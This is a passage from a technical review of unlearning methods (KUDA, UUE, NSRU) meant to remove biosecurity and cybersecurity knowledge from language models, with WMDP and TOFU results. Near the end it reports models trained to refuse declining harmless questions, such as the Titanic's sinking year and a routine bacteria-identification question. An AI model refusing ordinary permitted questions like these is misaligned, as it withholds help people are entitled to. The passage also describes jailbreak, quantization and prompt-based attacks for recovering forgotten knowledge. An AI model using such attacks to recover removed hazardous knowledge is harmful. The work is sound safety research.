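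Tracing took more than two hours on Zephyr-7B, longer than ten passes of unlearning, so the team traces each model only once, using 1,000 factual statements on general topics. The procedure finds where a model recalls ordinary facts and is not specific to pathogens or malware. To justify reusing the result, the team repeated the tracing with questions about Harry Potter and BBC news articles, and the feed-forward scores were again highest in the early layers. They did not repeat it with hazardous questions. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) also uses 1,000 general prompts to choose its layers.

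Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, traced hazardous knowledge by pairing each hazardous WMDP question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapping activations between the two. Putting the harmless activation into the hazardous question tests whether a module is necessary for the answer, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. The top fifth of modules accounted for 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini. Hazardous knowledge is thus fairly concentrated in these models, but about half of the measured effect lies in the other modules.

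### From scores to four layers

KUDA takes the ten layers with the highest feed-forward scores, sorts them by depth and starts with the sixth of them. It then considers a window of four consecutive layers, from one before that layer to two after it. If at least three of the four are among the top ten, KUDA edits that window. Otherwise, it tries the next deeper candidate. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, this selects layers 6 to 9.

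The rule skips the start of the high-scoring range. In Zephyr-7B, layers 3 to 6 score highest, but when Fang and colleagues edited them, the model kept much of the hazardous knowledge and lost much of its general ability. Layers 10 to 12 can also score highly, and editing them severely damaged the model's general ability. The window works because its designers used trial edits, as well as the scores, to learn which part of the range to use.

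An ablation that replaces one part of the method at a time confirms that the choice of layers matters. Editing layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not cause effective forgetting, while selections within layers 4 to 9 consistently worked well. But the high-scoring layers are also early ones, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the tracing score from that of depth. A better test would compare high- and low-scoring layers at similar depths.

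Researchers who skip tracing choose nearly the same layers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) follows RMU's convention of measuring the loss at layer 7 and training layers 5 to 7. *GROM* (2026) edits only layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, also by convention. For these models, tracing adds little to a rule of thumb, though it may still help with an unfamiliar architecture.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit will work

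Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing shows where to edit. If it does, edits should work better where the tracing effect is stronger. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the effect at several layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers.

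The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Much of the layer's influence probably comes from the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. The experiments also covered erasure, which is closer to unlearning and lowers the probability of the true answer. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 0.3 percentage points of the variation.

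Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running vector. An edit may therefore succeed in a layer far from where the model stores the fact. Their experiments covered short factual statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger bodies of technical knowledge could behave differently.

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. KUDA needs less from tracing, because it averages over many facts and only has to find a region that works for most of them. An average could be useful even if the individual scores are not. In KUDA's own experiments, however, the layers with the highest averages worked badly.

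Overriding a fact is enough to change a model's answer, but removing it requires changing the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They let each group's details change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were stored. Existing unlearning methods scored well on the models' answers but mostly missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient method given the true location erased the details and resisted those attacks.

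The location of an edit can therefore affect whether removal lasts, even when it hardly changes the immediate answer. However, Boglioni and colleagues deliberately confined the information to particular weights, and ordinary training may spread it more widely. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises a related concern that tracing tends to find the components that extract an answer. If an edit leaves the earlier lookup stage intact, an attacker may be able to extract the same fact another way. KUDA's layer ablation measured forgetting and general ability but not resistance to recovery, so it does not show whether hazardous knowledge is stored in layers 6 to 9.

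### Turning the representation away from its original direction

After choosing the layers, Fang and colleagues train the model to represent hazardous text differently. When a model reads "Apple CEO", for instance, the vector in these layers may already encode an association with "Tim Cook", which later layers use to answer. Changing the vector's direction disrupts that association.

Let h(x) be the activations at the last selected layer, h_0(x) those of the original model, and s(x) the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The forgetting loss is

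L_forget = −(2/β) E_forget [ log σ( β(1 − s(x)) ) ],

where σ is again the logistic function. RMU pulls hazardous activations towards one random vector of a set length, while KUDA only moves them away from where they were.

The constant β controls how long this push continues. Differentiating the expression inside the average, including its factor of −2/β, with respect to s gives

2σ( −β(1 − s) ).

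This equals 1 at s = 1 for every β. After the vector turns 90 degrees, the value is 0.95 for β = 0.1, 0.54 for β = 1 and 0.24 for β = 2. A small β therefore keeps the push near full strength, which explains why it produces stronger forgetting. The paper describes the aim as reducing the cosine from 1 to 0, but the loss keeps falling past 90 degrees, until the vector points the opposite way.

In the unedited model, the two vectors coincide and their cosine is at its maximum, so its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The vectors can begin to turn apart only after some small disturbance, such as rounding error, makes the gradient nonzero.

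For ordinary text, KUDA penalises the distance between h(x) and h_0(x). It adds the two losses without the weight α that RMU and gradient difference use. This removes one tuning constant, but β and the projector threshold must still be set to balance forgetting against retention.

### Projecting the gradient at every step

AlphaEdit calculates its weight change in one step, whereas KUDA takes many small steps and projects each gradient with P. In plain gradient descent, the sum of these steps also lies in the near-null subspace, so the protection covers the whole edit. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight separately, which can move the update outside the subspace even after projection.

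The projection applies to the gradient of the combined loss, so the retain term can correct only disturbances that the edit causes through the near-null directions. It cannot make changes along the directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

Collecting keys from a large retain set is slow, so Fang and colleagues also tried random samples from a set of 61,000 texts. The eigenvalues hardly changed, and small adjustments to the threshold kept the results close to the best ones. But AlphaEdit lost specificity with a smaller sample, which a general score can miss.

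### The threshold below which forgetting fails

KUDA's threshold τ serves the same purpose as γ in the general method. If τ is too low, the edit has too few directions left to change the hazardous representations enough.

To find this point, the team uses a score called knowledge removal degree (KRD). For WMDP, they first calculate how much of the model's accuracy above 25% disappeared, separately for biology and cybersecurity:

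F = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 25).

A new accuracy below 25% counts as 25%, so a model gains nothing by scoring below chance. KRD is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which is low if either one is low.

The researchers tune τ and β in two stages. They first fix β at 0.1, its most aggressive setting, and lower τ until KRD drops below 0.9. They call this value of τ the stability boundary and set τ slightly above it. Then they try β at 0.1, 1 and 2 to recover some general ability. For Zephyr-7B, the boundary was 0.001, and they chose τ = 0.002 and β = 2.

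At or below the boundary, KUDA fails to remove the target knowledge thoroughly, and changing β has little effect on retention. Both results make sense if the projector deletes most of the hazardous gradient. A hundredfold change in UUE's threshold barely affected scores on the TOFU task, but KUDA shows a clear trade-off over a tenfold range, from 0.0003 to 0.003, so the threshold can matter a great deal for hazardous knowledge.

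The best threshold also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model and found that those whose representations overlapped less balanced forgetting and retention better under all three unlearning algorithms. KUDA's thresholds were 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.004 for Qwen3-8B, but these values do not measure overlap directly, because models also differ in the size of their activations.

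The tuning procedure has two weaknesses. KRD comes from the same tests as the final results, so the chosen settings may suit those tests unusually well. According to Fang and colleagues, the same settings can also give different results on different hardware, so users may need to repeat the search.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

In the main experiment, the forget set contained biology papers and code related to cybersecurity, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. Lower WMDP scores in the table mean more forgetting, and 25 is the chance level.

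| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.6 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 30.0 | 26.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUDA | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
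| Qwen3-8B | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

On Zephyr-7B, the two methods are practically tied. RMU scores 0.7 points lower on biology and KUDA scores 1.1 points lower on cybersecurity, but these differences are well within chance for tests of this size. KUDA's MMLU score is only 0.2 points higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting is again similar, but MMLU drops by 2.7 points with KUDA and 5.0 with RMU.

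The largest gap is on Qwen3-8B, where KUDA removes more hazardous knowledge than RMU and scores almost nine points higher on MMLU. Fang and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result to Qwen's different architecture. Tuning may be another reason. They say they took the settings for competing methods from earlier papers, and the paper that introduced RMU predates Qwen3, but they set KUDA's β, threshold and learning rate specifically for this model.

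The KUDA paper reports that the method removes 88.8% of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. This figure is the KRD score, which is based entirely on multiple-choice accuracy. Accuracy fell by 33.9 of the 38.8 points above chance in biology (87.3%) and by 17.0 of 18.8 in cybersecurity (90.3%), and the harmonic mean of those two percentages is 88.8%. Nobody measured what share of the knowledge was removed from the weights. Gradient ascent gets a higher KRD of 92.4% on the same model, but it lowers the model's MMLU score to 33.0.

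KUDA achieved strong forgetting even though its tracing was general. Das and Roy located hazardous knowledge directly, yet their method left Qwen3-8B at 37.8 on biology and 39.9 on cybersecurity. The two studies used different test set-ups, and the unedited model scored 64.8 on biology in theirs and 74.2 in KUDA's. Still, there is no sign here that tracing the hazards themselves leads to more forgetting.

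### Separating the effect of the projection from the loss

KUDA differs from RMU in both its loss and its projection, so the main results do not show which difference helps. Fang and colleagues therefore combined each loss with each of two ways of protecting ordinary text, the projection or a retain term with an adjustable weight α. They did not test a version without protection.

The KUDA paper made the WMDP task harder by replacing Wikipedia with harmless text on subjects close to the hazards. In the second task, MUSE-Books, a model must forget the Harry Potter novels but retain the contents of a Harry Potter fan wiki. Each cell below gives a score for how much of the forgotten material remains (lower is better), then a score for retention (higher is better).

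| Task and loss | Weighted retain term | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, RMU's loss | 28.2 / 51.9 | 27.5 / 51.2 |
| WMDP, KUDA's loss | 28.6 / 52.5 | 27.4 / 55.5 |
| MUSE-Books, RMU's loss | 30.9 / 58.4 | 34.6 / 53.6 |
| MUSE-Books, KUDA's loss | 31.7 / 56.0 | 32.5 / 63.1 |

With KUDA's loss, the projection raised retention by 3.0 points on WMDP and 7.2 on MUSE-Books, while forgetting stayed about the same. With RMU's loss, it slightly reduced retention on WMDP and made both scores worse on MUSE-Books. Adding a null-space projection therefore does not improve every unlearning method.

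KUDA's loss did not help much by itself either. With the weighted retain term, it was 0.6 points better than RMU's loss at retention on WMDP and 2.4 points worse on MUSE-Books. The benefit appeared only when the loss was combined with the projection.

The KUDA paper attributes the result to the asymmetry of KUDA's loss, which uses an angle for forgetting and a distance for retention, while RMU uses squared distances for both. The size of the required change may also matter. RMU pulls the activations towards a distant target. Under the projection, this may take a large weight change, which would cause the kind of damage outside the retain sample shown in the worked example. KUDA's loss has no fixed target, and its push weakens as the vector turns. The ablation does not test this explanation, or whether a threshold tuned for RMU's loss would have worked better.

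The size of the gain on WMDP is uncertain because Fang and colleagues report MMLU scores of both 55.5 and 54.5 for full KUDA, in separate comparisons with the same kind of retain set. Using the lower score would reduce the gain from 3.0 to 2.0 points. The improvement on MUSE-Books is large enough that a one-point discrepancy would not change the conclusion.

### What the angle between the gradients shows

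To explain the better retention, the team measured the angle between the gradients of the forgetting and retention losses during 600 training steps on the harder WMDP task. If the angle is θ, a small step of size η that reduces the forgetting loss changes the retention loss by approximately

−η ‖g_f‖ ‖g_r‖ cos θ,

where g_f and g_r are the two gradients. At 90 degrees the change is zero. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, so a step that improves forgetting increases the retention loss.

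The angles between the gradients were mostly between 90 and 120 degrees for RMU, especially early in training, and stayed around 90 for KUDA. At similar levels of forgetting, RMU scored 51.9 on MMLU and KUDA scored 54.5, which fits the idea that less conflict between the gradients leads to less damage.

However, an angle of 90 degrees can arise without any special mechanism, because two unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The result suggests that KUDA avoids the conflict seen with RMU, but the comparison changes both the loss and the projection, so it cannot show which is responsible.

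### Attempts to bring the knowledge back

Fang and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of attack could recover forgotten material. Two of these tests used only the Harry Potter and BBC News tasks. In the first, an attacker uses the model's token probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. KUDA's results were fairly close to those of a reference model that had never trained on the forgotten texts, while RMU's were fairly close on the books but not on the news.

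The second attack adds a short instruction to focus on the important words in a question. This raised RMU's accuracy above the reference model's. KUDA's accuracy stayed below the reference model's even under attack.

Only the third test, quantization, included hazardous knowledge. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding can cancel the small weight changes made by unlearning. KUDA's changes survived 4-bit quantization in Zephyr-7B, which scored 29.3 on biology and 26.4 on cybersecurity, about the same as before. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also showed no recovery. However, Llama's MMLU score fell from 60.6 to 52.9, so a general loss of ability may have hidden a small return of knowledge.

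Very low scores on forgotten material can also mean that an edit has gone too far. On questions about the forgotten BBC articles, the KUDA model scored 0.3, while the reference model, which had never trained on them, scored 33.3. On the easiest TOFU task, KUDA's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 13%, against 41% for a model trained without the forgotten authors. A model that never learned a fact can still make a sensible guess, and KUDA also seems to disrupt that ability on the targeted questions, though Fang and colleagues treat forgetting beyond the reference as complete removal. KUDA's general TOFU score, however, stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's.

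The evidence that KUDA removes biology and cybersecurity knowledge consists of multiple-choice scores measured before and after quantization. None of these tests involved retraining the model on part of the forgotten material to see whether the rest returned.

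## UUE and NSRU: scrambling the hazardous answer or replacing it with a safe one

A null-space constraint limits where an edit can act, but not how the model should respond when asked about the forgotten material. When AlphaEdit is used for unlearning, the edit steers the model towards a refusal. KUDA turns the internal representation away from its old direction and specifies no reply. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call these approaches targeted and untargeted unlearning. Targeted unlearning prescribes a reply, such as "Sorry, I don't know", while untargeted unlearning only requires that the model not reveal the forgotten answer.

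UUE (untargeted unlearning via null-space-guided editing), a 2026 method, scrambles the representation behind the original answer. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NSRU (null-space constrained response-specified unlearning), which instead trains the model to give a safe answer written in advance. Both methods compute a projector from retained text and apply it on the input side of the edit.

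### An adapter after the feed-forward layer

Wang and colleagues insert a d × d matrix U, called an adapter, just after the feed-forward layer in several neighbouring blocks. U multiplies that layer's output and starts as the identity matrix, so it has no effect at first. Unlearning changes only U and leaves the model's original weights alone, so anyone who can delete the adapter gets the original model back.

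Let K_F hold the feed-forward outputs for every token in the forget set. These are the adapter's keys. Let A_F hold vectors that represent the original answers. The obvious way to forget is to push the adapter's output as far from A_F as possible, by minimising

−‖(U + Δ)K_F − A_F‖².

This loss has no minimum. Once Δ is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the squared distance, so the loss keeps falling as the edit grows. The projector doesn't prevent this because it restricts the directions of the edit but not its size.

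UUE replaces the distance from A_F with the distance to −A_F, the point on the opposite side of the origin:

‖(U + Δ)K_F + A_F‖².

This loss cannot fall below zero, and together with a penalty on the size of the edit it has exactly one solution.

### Strengthening the old answer in order to reverse it

To build A_F for UUE, Wang and colleagues start with the feed-forward output k at each token of a forget example. With the model frozen, they use gradient descent to find an addition δ that makes the original answer more likely. The sum a = k + δ becomes one column of A_F, and −a becomes the target for that token. AlphaEdit also searches for an addition δ, but it looks for one that produces the new answer and keeps it without reversing the sign.

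With P for the projector and λ for the weight of the size penalty, the update is

X = −(K_F + A_F) K_Fᵀ P (K_F K_Fᵀ P + λI)⁻¹.

This is AlphaEdit's formula without the term for earlier edits. The gap R between the target and the current output is now −A_F − K_F. UUE therefore has a target inside the network, and is untargeted only in that nobody chose the words of the reply.

For a single token, the edit closes a fraction f = ‖Pk‖² / (‖Pk‖² + λ) of this gap, so the adapter's output becomes

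k − f(2k + δ) = (1 − 2f)k − fδ.

At f = 0.5, the layer's original output k cancels out, leaving −δ/2. At f = 1, the output is −(k + δ). Besides the information that leads to the forgotten answer, k contains whatever else the layer contributes at that token, perhaps including cues about grammar, and the edit reverses that too. AlphaEdit's target, v + δ, keeps the old output and adds to it, so it should disrupt fluency less.

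Real forget sets contain far more tokens than the adapter has dimensions, so no single matrix can match every target exactly. The formula finds the matrix that comes closest overall. On the easiest TOFU task, this computation took only 5.5% of UUE's running time, and computing the projector and the targets took most of the rest.

The low-rank variant, UUE-L, keeps the same targets and projector but writes the edit as BAP, where B is a d × r matrix and A is r × d. In Zephyr-7B, where d is 4,096 and r is 32, this reduces the trainable values per layer from 16.8 million to about 262,000. B and A have no joint closed-form solution, so UUE-L updates them alternately by gradient descent.

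### UUE's results on hazardous knowledge

The table shows accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Original | 53.3 | 33.4 | 43.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | UUE | 40.5 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-1.5 | UUE-L | 41.8 | 29.3 | 41.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.5 | 44.5 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE-L | 35.8 | 33.1 | 49.3 |
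| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B | UUE | 45.2 | 27.4 | 71.0 |

On Zephyr-7B, UUE removed about 70% of the above-chance accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity, but lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. KUDA's reported results on the same model are much better, with lower scores in both subjects and a loss of only one MMLU point. Yi-34B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but its biology score of 45.2 is still far above chance. A larger model has wider layers, which may leave more unused directions for the edit, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

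They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model's reported scores, 47.2 in biology and 70.8 in cybersecurity, appear to be swapped, because every other model in the study scores higher in biology than in cybersecurity. If they are swapped, UUE lowered biology from 70.8 to 31.6 and cybersecurity from 47.2 to 22.9. MMLU fell from 63.1 to 59.0.

The MMLU figures may be stricter than those in other papers, because Wang and colleagues say their average focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Their general set-up uses a retain set of harmless academic papers and Wikipedia text, but their account of this experiment mentions only Wikipedia. If they used Wikipedia alone, the projector had little information about the harmless biology and computing that the MMLU score emphasises, which could explain part of the loss on Zephyr-7B.

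### Where to place the adapter

Wang and colleagues compared three groups of six layers in Phi-1.5 on forgetting 1% of TOFU's invented authors. Overlap is again the ROUGE-L score.

| Edited layers | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.672 |
| 10–15 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.655 | 0.920 |

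Edits to early layers damaged the answers the model was meant to retain, probably because every later layer received the disturbed vectors. Edits to late layers did little harm but left much of the material it was meant to forget. The choice of layers mattered far more than the projector's threshold.

Wang and colleagues placed the adapters in layers 12 to 18 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, citing earlier findings about middle layers, but they report no layer comparison for this model. In the KUDA experiments on the same model, forgetting was effective within layers 4 to 9 and slight in layers 12 to 15. The two methods change different matrices, so the best layers may differ, but a poor choice of layers could be one reason for UUE's weaker result on Zephyr-7B.

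### What the retain-set experiment covers

UUE's scores on TOFU held up under moderate cuts to the Wikipedia sample. But the retain set also contained questions about the authors the model was meant to remember, and the experiment left these questions in place even though they closely resemble the forget set. It therefore doesn't show how UUE would perform if no such examples were available.

For hazardous knowledge, closely related harmless examples are harder to collect than extra Wikipedia pages. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), which describes a related low-rank method, also lists as a limitation that the quality of the subspaces depends on the small samples of forget and retain data used to compute them.

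### Broken answers

UUE's reversal of the target clearly helps it forget. Wang and colleagues also ran the naive distance loss with the projector in place. On the 1% task with Phi-1.5, the overlap with forgotten answers fell from 0.953 to 0.710 with the naive loss and to 0.318 with UUE, which also did slightly better on the retained authors. UUE's overlap was even lower than the 0.438 of a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors.

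In the sample answers, the edited Phi-1.5 responded to a question about where an invented author was born with "I can't reliably the birthplace". Asked what inspired the book *Kazakhstan Echoes*, it began "Kazakhstan Echoes is a reflection of Nikol" and stopped. Asked for two book titles, it produced a sentence about students "in transition to adults". Some replies resembled normal refusals, though the method is not designed to produce them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples illustrate forgetting but do not establish answer quality.

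Training on refusals did not guarantee good text either. In the same examples, a model trained with fixed refusals answered one question with "I'm sorry sorry sorry" and invented a literary prize in its answer to another. Phi-1.5 is small, and a stronger model might handle both kinds of edit better.

On Llama-2-7B, UUE's advantage over refusal training was small. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, UUE scored 0.482 on forgotten answers and 0.889 on retained ones, against 0.518 and 0.872 for a model trained to say "I don't know". Forget quality was below one in a million for every method here, so none came close to matching a model trained without those authors.

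### NSRU's safe answer

NSRU needs three texts for each forget example: a question x, the old answer y⁻ and a safe answer y⁺. Another language model writes the safe answers before training starts. Each safe answer begins with a short prefix that explains why the question falls within the forbidden topic, followed by a reply for the user.

One TOFU question is about the profession of an invented author's father, and the old answer is that he is a civil engineer. The safe answer starts with a prefix classifying the question as a request for personal family information, which the model should not disclose. The model then declines to answer and offers to talk about literary themes or culture instead.

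The idea of a structured target comes from *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, TRU, trains a model on reasoning followed by a refusal, so the model learns which questions to refuse as well as how to word the refusal. NSRU shortens the reasoning to a prefix and adds a null-space constraint.

Write ℓ(y|x) for the average negative log-probability per token of answer y to question x. NSRU minimises

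L = E_forget[ ℓ(y⁺|x) ] − λ_f E_forget[ ℓ(y⁻|x) ] + λ_r E_retain[ ℓ(y|x) ].

The first term trains the model to give the safe answer, the second makes the old answer less likely, and the third preserves the answers to retained questions. The second term uses gradient ascent, which is unbounded, and the projector cannot bound it, as with UUE's naive loss. NSRU relies on the other two terms and a limit of 300 training steps to keep the model from collapsing.

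### A projected low-rank update

NSRU builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. NSRU inserts the projector:

W' = W + sBAP,

where s is a fixed scale. Because P is part of the formula, every value of B and A respects the constraint. NSRU's update therefore cannot drift outside the allowed subspace during training, as KUDA's can.

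Ju and colleagues apply these updates to the four attention matrices in each of the last 16 layers and leave the feed-forward layers unchanged. KUDA avoids the attention weights because changing them damaged general ability. NSRU's results show that attention updates can avoid this damage, at least with its combination of losses and projector.

NSRU's constraint is fairly loose. For each matrix, Ju and colleagues compute at most 128 leading directions of the retained inputs, then protect enough of these to cover 90% of the energy in the 128. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 input dimensions, so at least 3,968 remain open to the edit, including some that ordinary text uses. NSRU also records only one vector per retained example, at the last token of the question or text, so it doesn't directly protect other positions. UUE records a vector at every token.

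They also do not subtract the average activation from the data before finding the leading directions. If that average is large, one or two directions could hold most of the energy, and NSRU would protect very few directions. The main text does not give the number of protected directions.

### NSRU's results on hazardous knowledge

Ju and colleagues tested NSRU on Zephyr-7B. Besides the full MMLU score, they report the average score on harmless subjects close to each hazard, such as college biology and genetics for biosecurity. Unlearning is most likely to damage harmless knowledge in these subjects.

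| Hazard | Version | WMDP | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original | 63.6 | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| Biology | NSRU | 27.3 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Cyber | Original | 44.7 | 57.7 | 55.3 |
| Cyber | NSRU | 27.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

Both hazard scores fell close to the level of random guessing, while general knowledge stayed almost intact. Scores dropped one point on subjects neighbouring biology and three points on those neighbouring cybersecurity. MMLU's computing subjects have only about 100 questions each, so the three-point drop could be noise.

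These figures look much better than UUE's, but the tasks differ. NSRU's separate MMLU scores for biology and cybersecurity indicate that each hazard had its own edited model. UUE's results give one MMLU score for both hazards, which suggests a single edit, and removing both at once is probably harder. The competing methods in the NSRU study also did unusually badly. RMU's MMLU score was 23.0 in the biology test, while the KUDA paper reports 56.9 for RMU on the same model. NSRU's lead over these methods is therefore less informative than its scores before and after editing.

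A more serious uncertainty is the source of the forget set. NSRU requires questions with answers, but WMDP supplies its hazardous training material as plain documents, and the team does not explain in the main text how it obtained the questions. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, deliberately assumed that unlearning methods would have no access to the test questions, because they wanted a method to remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. If NSRU's training questions closely resembled the test questions, its scores would overstate how broadly the model had forgotten the hazardous material.

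After NSRU, accuracy stayed low even when the language or wording of the prompt changed. In Chinese, Spanish and Russian, biology accuracy stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%. With jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, biology accuracy rose to at most 26.6% and cybersecurity accuracy to at most 29.5%.

### Which part of NSRU does the forgetting

The ablations isolate the effect of each part of the method when Llama-3.1-8B has to forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Extraction strength measures how much of the end of the old answer the model reproduces exactly when it predicts one token at a time. The last column gives the word overlap with the prepared safe answer.

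| Version | Extraction strength | Overlap, retained authors | Model utility | Match with safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.074 |
| NPO | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| TRU | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 | 0.482 |
| NSRU without the prefix | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.636 | 0.008 |
| NSRU without the safe-answer loss | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.603 | 0.000 |
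| NSRU without the penalty on the old answer | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.627 | 0.872 |
| NSRU without the retention loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.354 |
| NSRU without the projector | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 | 0.356 |

Without the penalty on the old answer, the model learned the safe replies very well, with a match of 0.872, but could still reproduce most of the old answers. A user who saw only the refusals would have thought the unlearning had worked. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a model can learn to refuse a question and still know the answer.

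Without the safe-answer loss, extraction also fell to zero, so the penalty alone was enough to stop the old answers. But the match with the safe answer was zero too, below the 0.074 that the original model got by answering normally. So little overlap in wording suggests broken or empty text. Removing just the prefix had nearly the same effect. The safe answer's role in NSRU is therefore to give the model something readable to say.

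The two aims conflict. When Ju and colleagues increased the penalty's weight, the match with the safe answer fell from 0.77 to 0.45. Increasing the retention loss's weight raised the overlap on retained authors from 0.86 to 0.98 but lowered the match from 0.52 to 0.38. At the default setting the match is only 0.482, so the model's replies often differ considerably from the safe answers it was supposed to learn.

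The projector raised the overlap on retained authors from 0.902 to 0.963 and utility from 0.612 to 0.686. The retention loss mattered far more, since without it utility fell to zero even with the projector in place. A constraint as loose as NSRU's is not enough on its own to protect the model against a penalty with no lower bound.

NSRU's forget quality was about one in a million on this task, while NPO scored 0.088 but badly damaged the model. A low score is less troubling for a method that teaches refusals, because forget quality compares the model with a reference that never learned about the forgotten authors but still tries to answer. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge such a model's replies, and it classed 74% of them as hallucinations (plausible but false statements). A model that refuses politely will differ from this reference, and few users would want it to match.

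### Does a refusal only hide the answer?

Wang and colleagues object that training on a fixed refusal may teach surface behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. Yuan and colleagues had already found a reason for this. In their experiments, training on refusals made the refusal more probable than the original answer but barely changed the answer's own probability, and the same weights can hold both.

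In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP biology with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They let the models answer freely and used a separate classifier to decide whether each reply implied the correct answer. By this measure, 70% of the original model's replies implied the correct answer, compared with 24% after refusal training with DPO and 2% after NPO, an untargeted method.

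NPO's low figure is hard to interpret, though, because the model had largely stopped producing language. It answered one question about virus synthesis by repeating the string "@nate". RMU, also untargeted, gave a sentence with no clear meaning. On a multiple-choice test, both models picked a wrong option. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, so a wrong choice did not mean that the model had lost one particular fact. After DPO, the model followed instructions and solved arithmetic problems about as well as the original.

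The WMDP results for UUE and NSRU are all multiple-choice scores, so the same ambiguity applies to both. The concern is greater for UUE because of its sample answers on TOFU. NSRU's training makes readable replies more likely, but its 27% accuracy is not evidence that the model gives the safe answer to a question about pathogens.

### Can a refusal spread to harmless questions?

A model trained to refuse may also start refusing questions it should answer. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people and then asked it about others. The three standard refusal methods they tested had a utility score of zero on the others, because the models treated them much like the forgotten people. Adding a loss that makes refusal less likely on retained questions raised the score to 0.53, compared with 0.61 for the original model. NSRU has no such loss and only trains the model on the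 correct answers to retained questions, though this was enough to keep the overlap at 0.96 on TOFU.

Liao and colleagues argue that reasoning prevents the refusal from spreading. When they removed the reasoning from TRU's targets, the score for specific answers to general questions fell from 2.56 to 0.15 out of 10. The DeepSeek model that judged the answers had also written the training targets, so it may have favoured its own style. But such a large drop is consistent with NSRU's results without the prefix.

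The description of the forbidden topic also matters. When Liao and colleagues changed it from "author profile" to "personal information", the model refused to give the release date of the first iPhone, on the grounds that the date might be personal. It also refused to give the year the Titanic sank. The boundary of the forbidden topic would be harder to draw for hazardous biology. Even with its normal targets, TRU declined to help a user determine whether the bacteria contaminating a cell culture were *Clostridium*, which is a routine laboratory question.

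A short, fixed refusal can stay confined to the forgotten topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that uses the fixed target "No idea". In 4,000 replies to questions close to the forgotten topics, the model refused or repeated fragments of a refusal 4.2% of the time. The rate varied from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. Changing the target to "Don't know that" also gave complete forgetting. For models that reason in writing before they answer, however, *R-TOFU* (2025) reports a better average score when the model reaches the refusal through reasoning (0.60) than when it gives a flat refusal (0.48).

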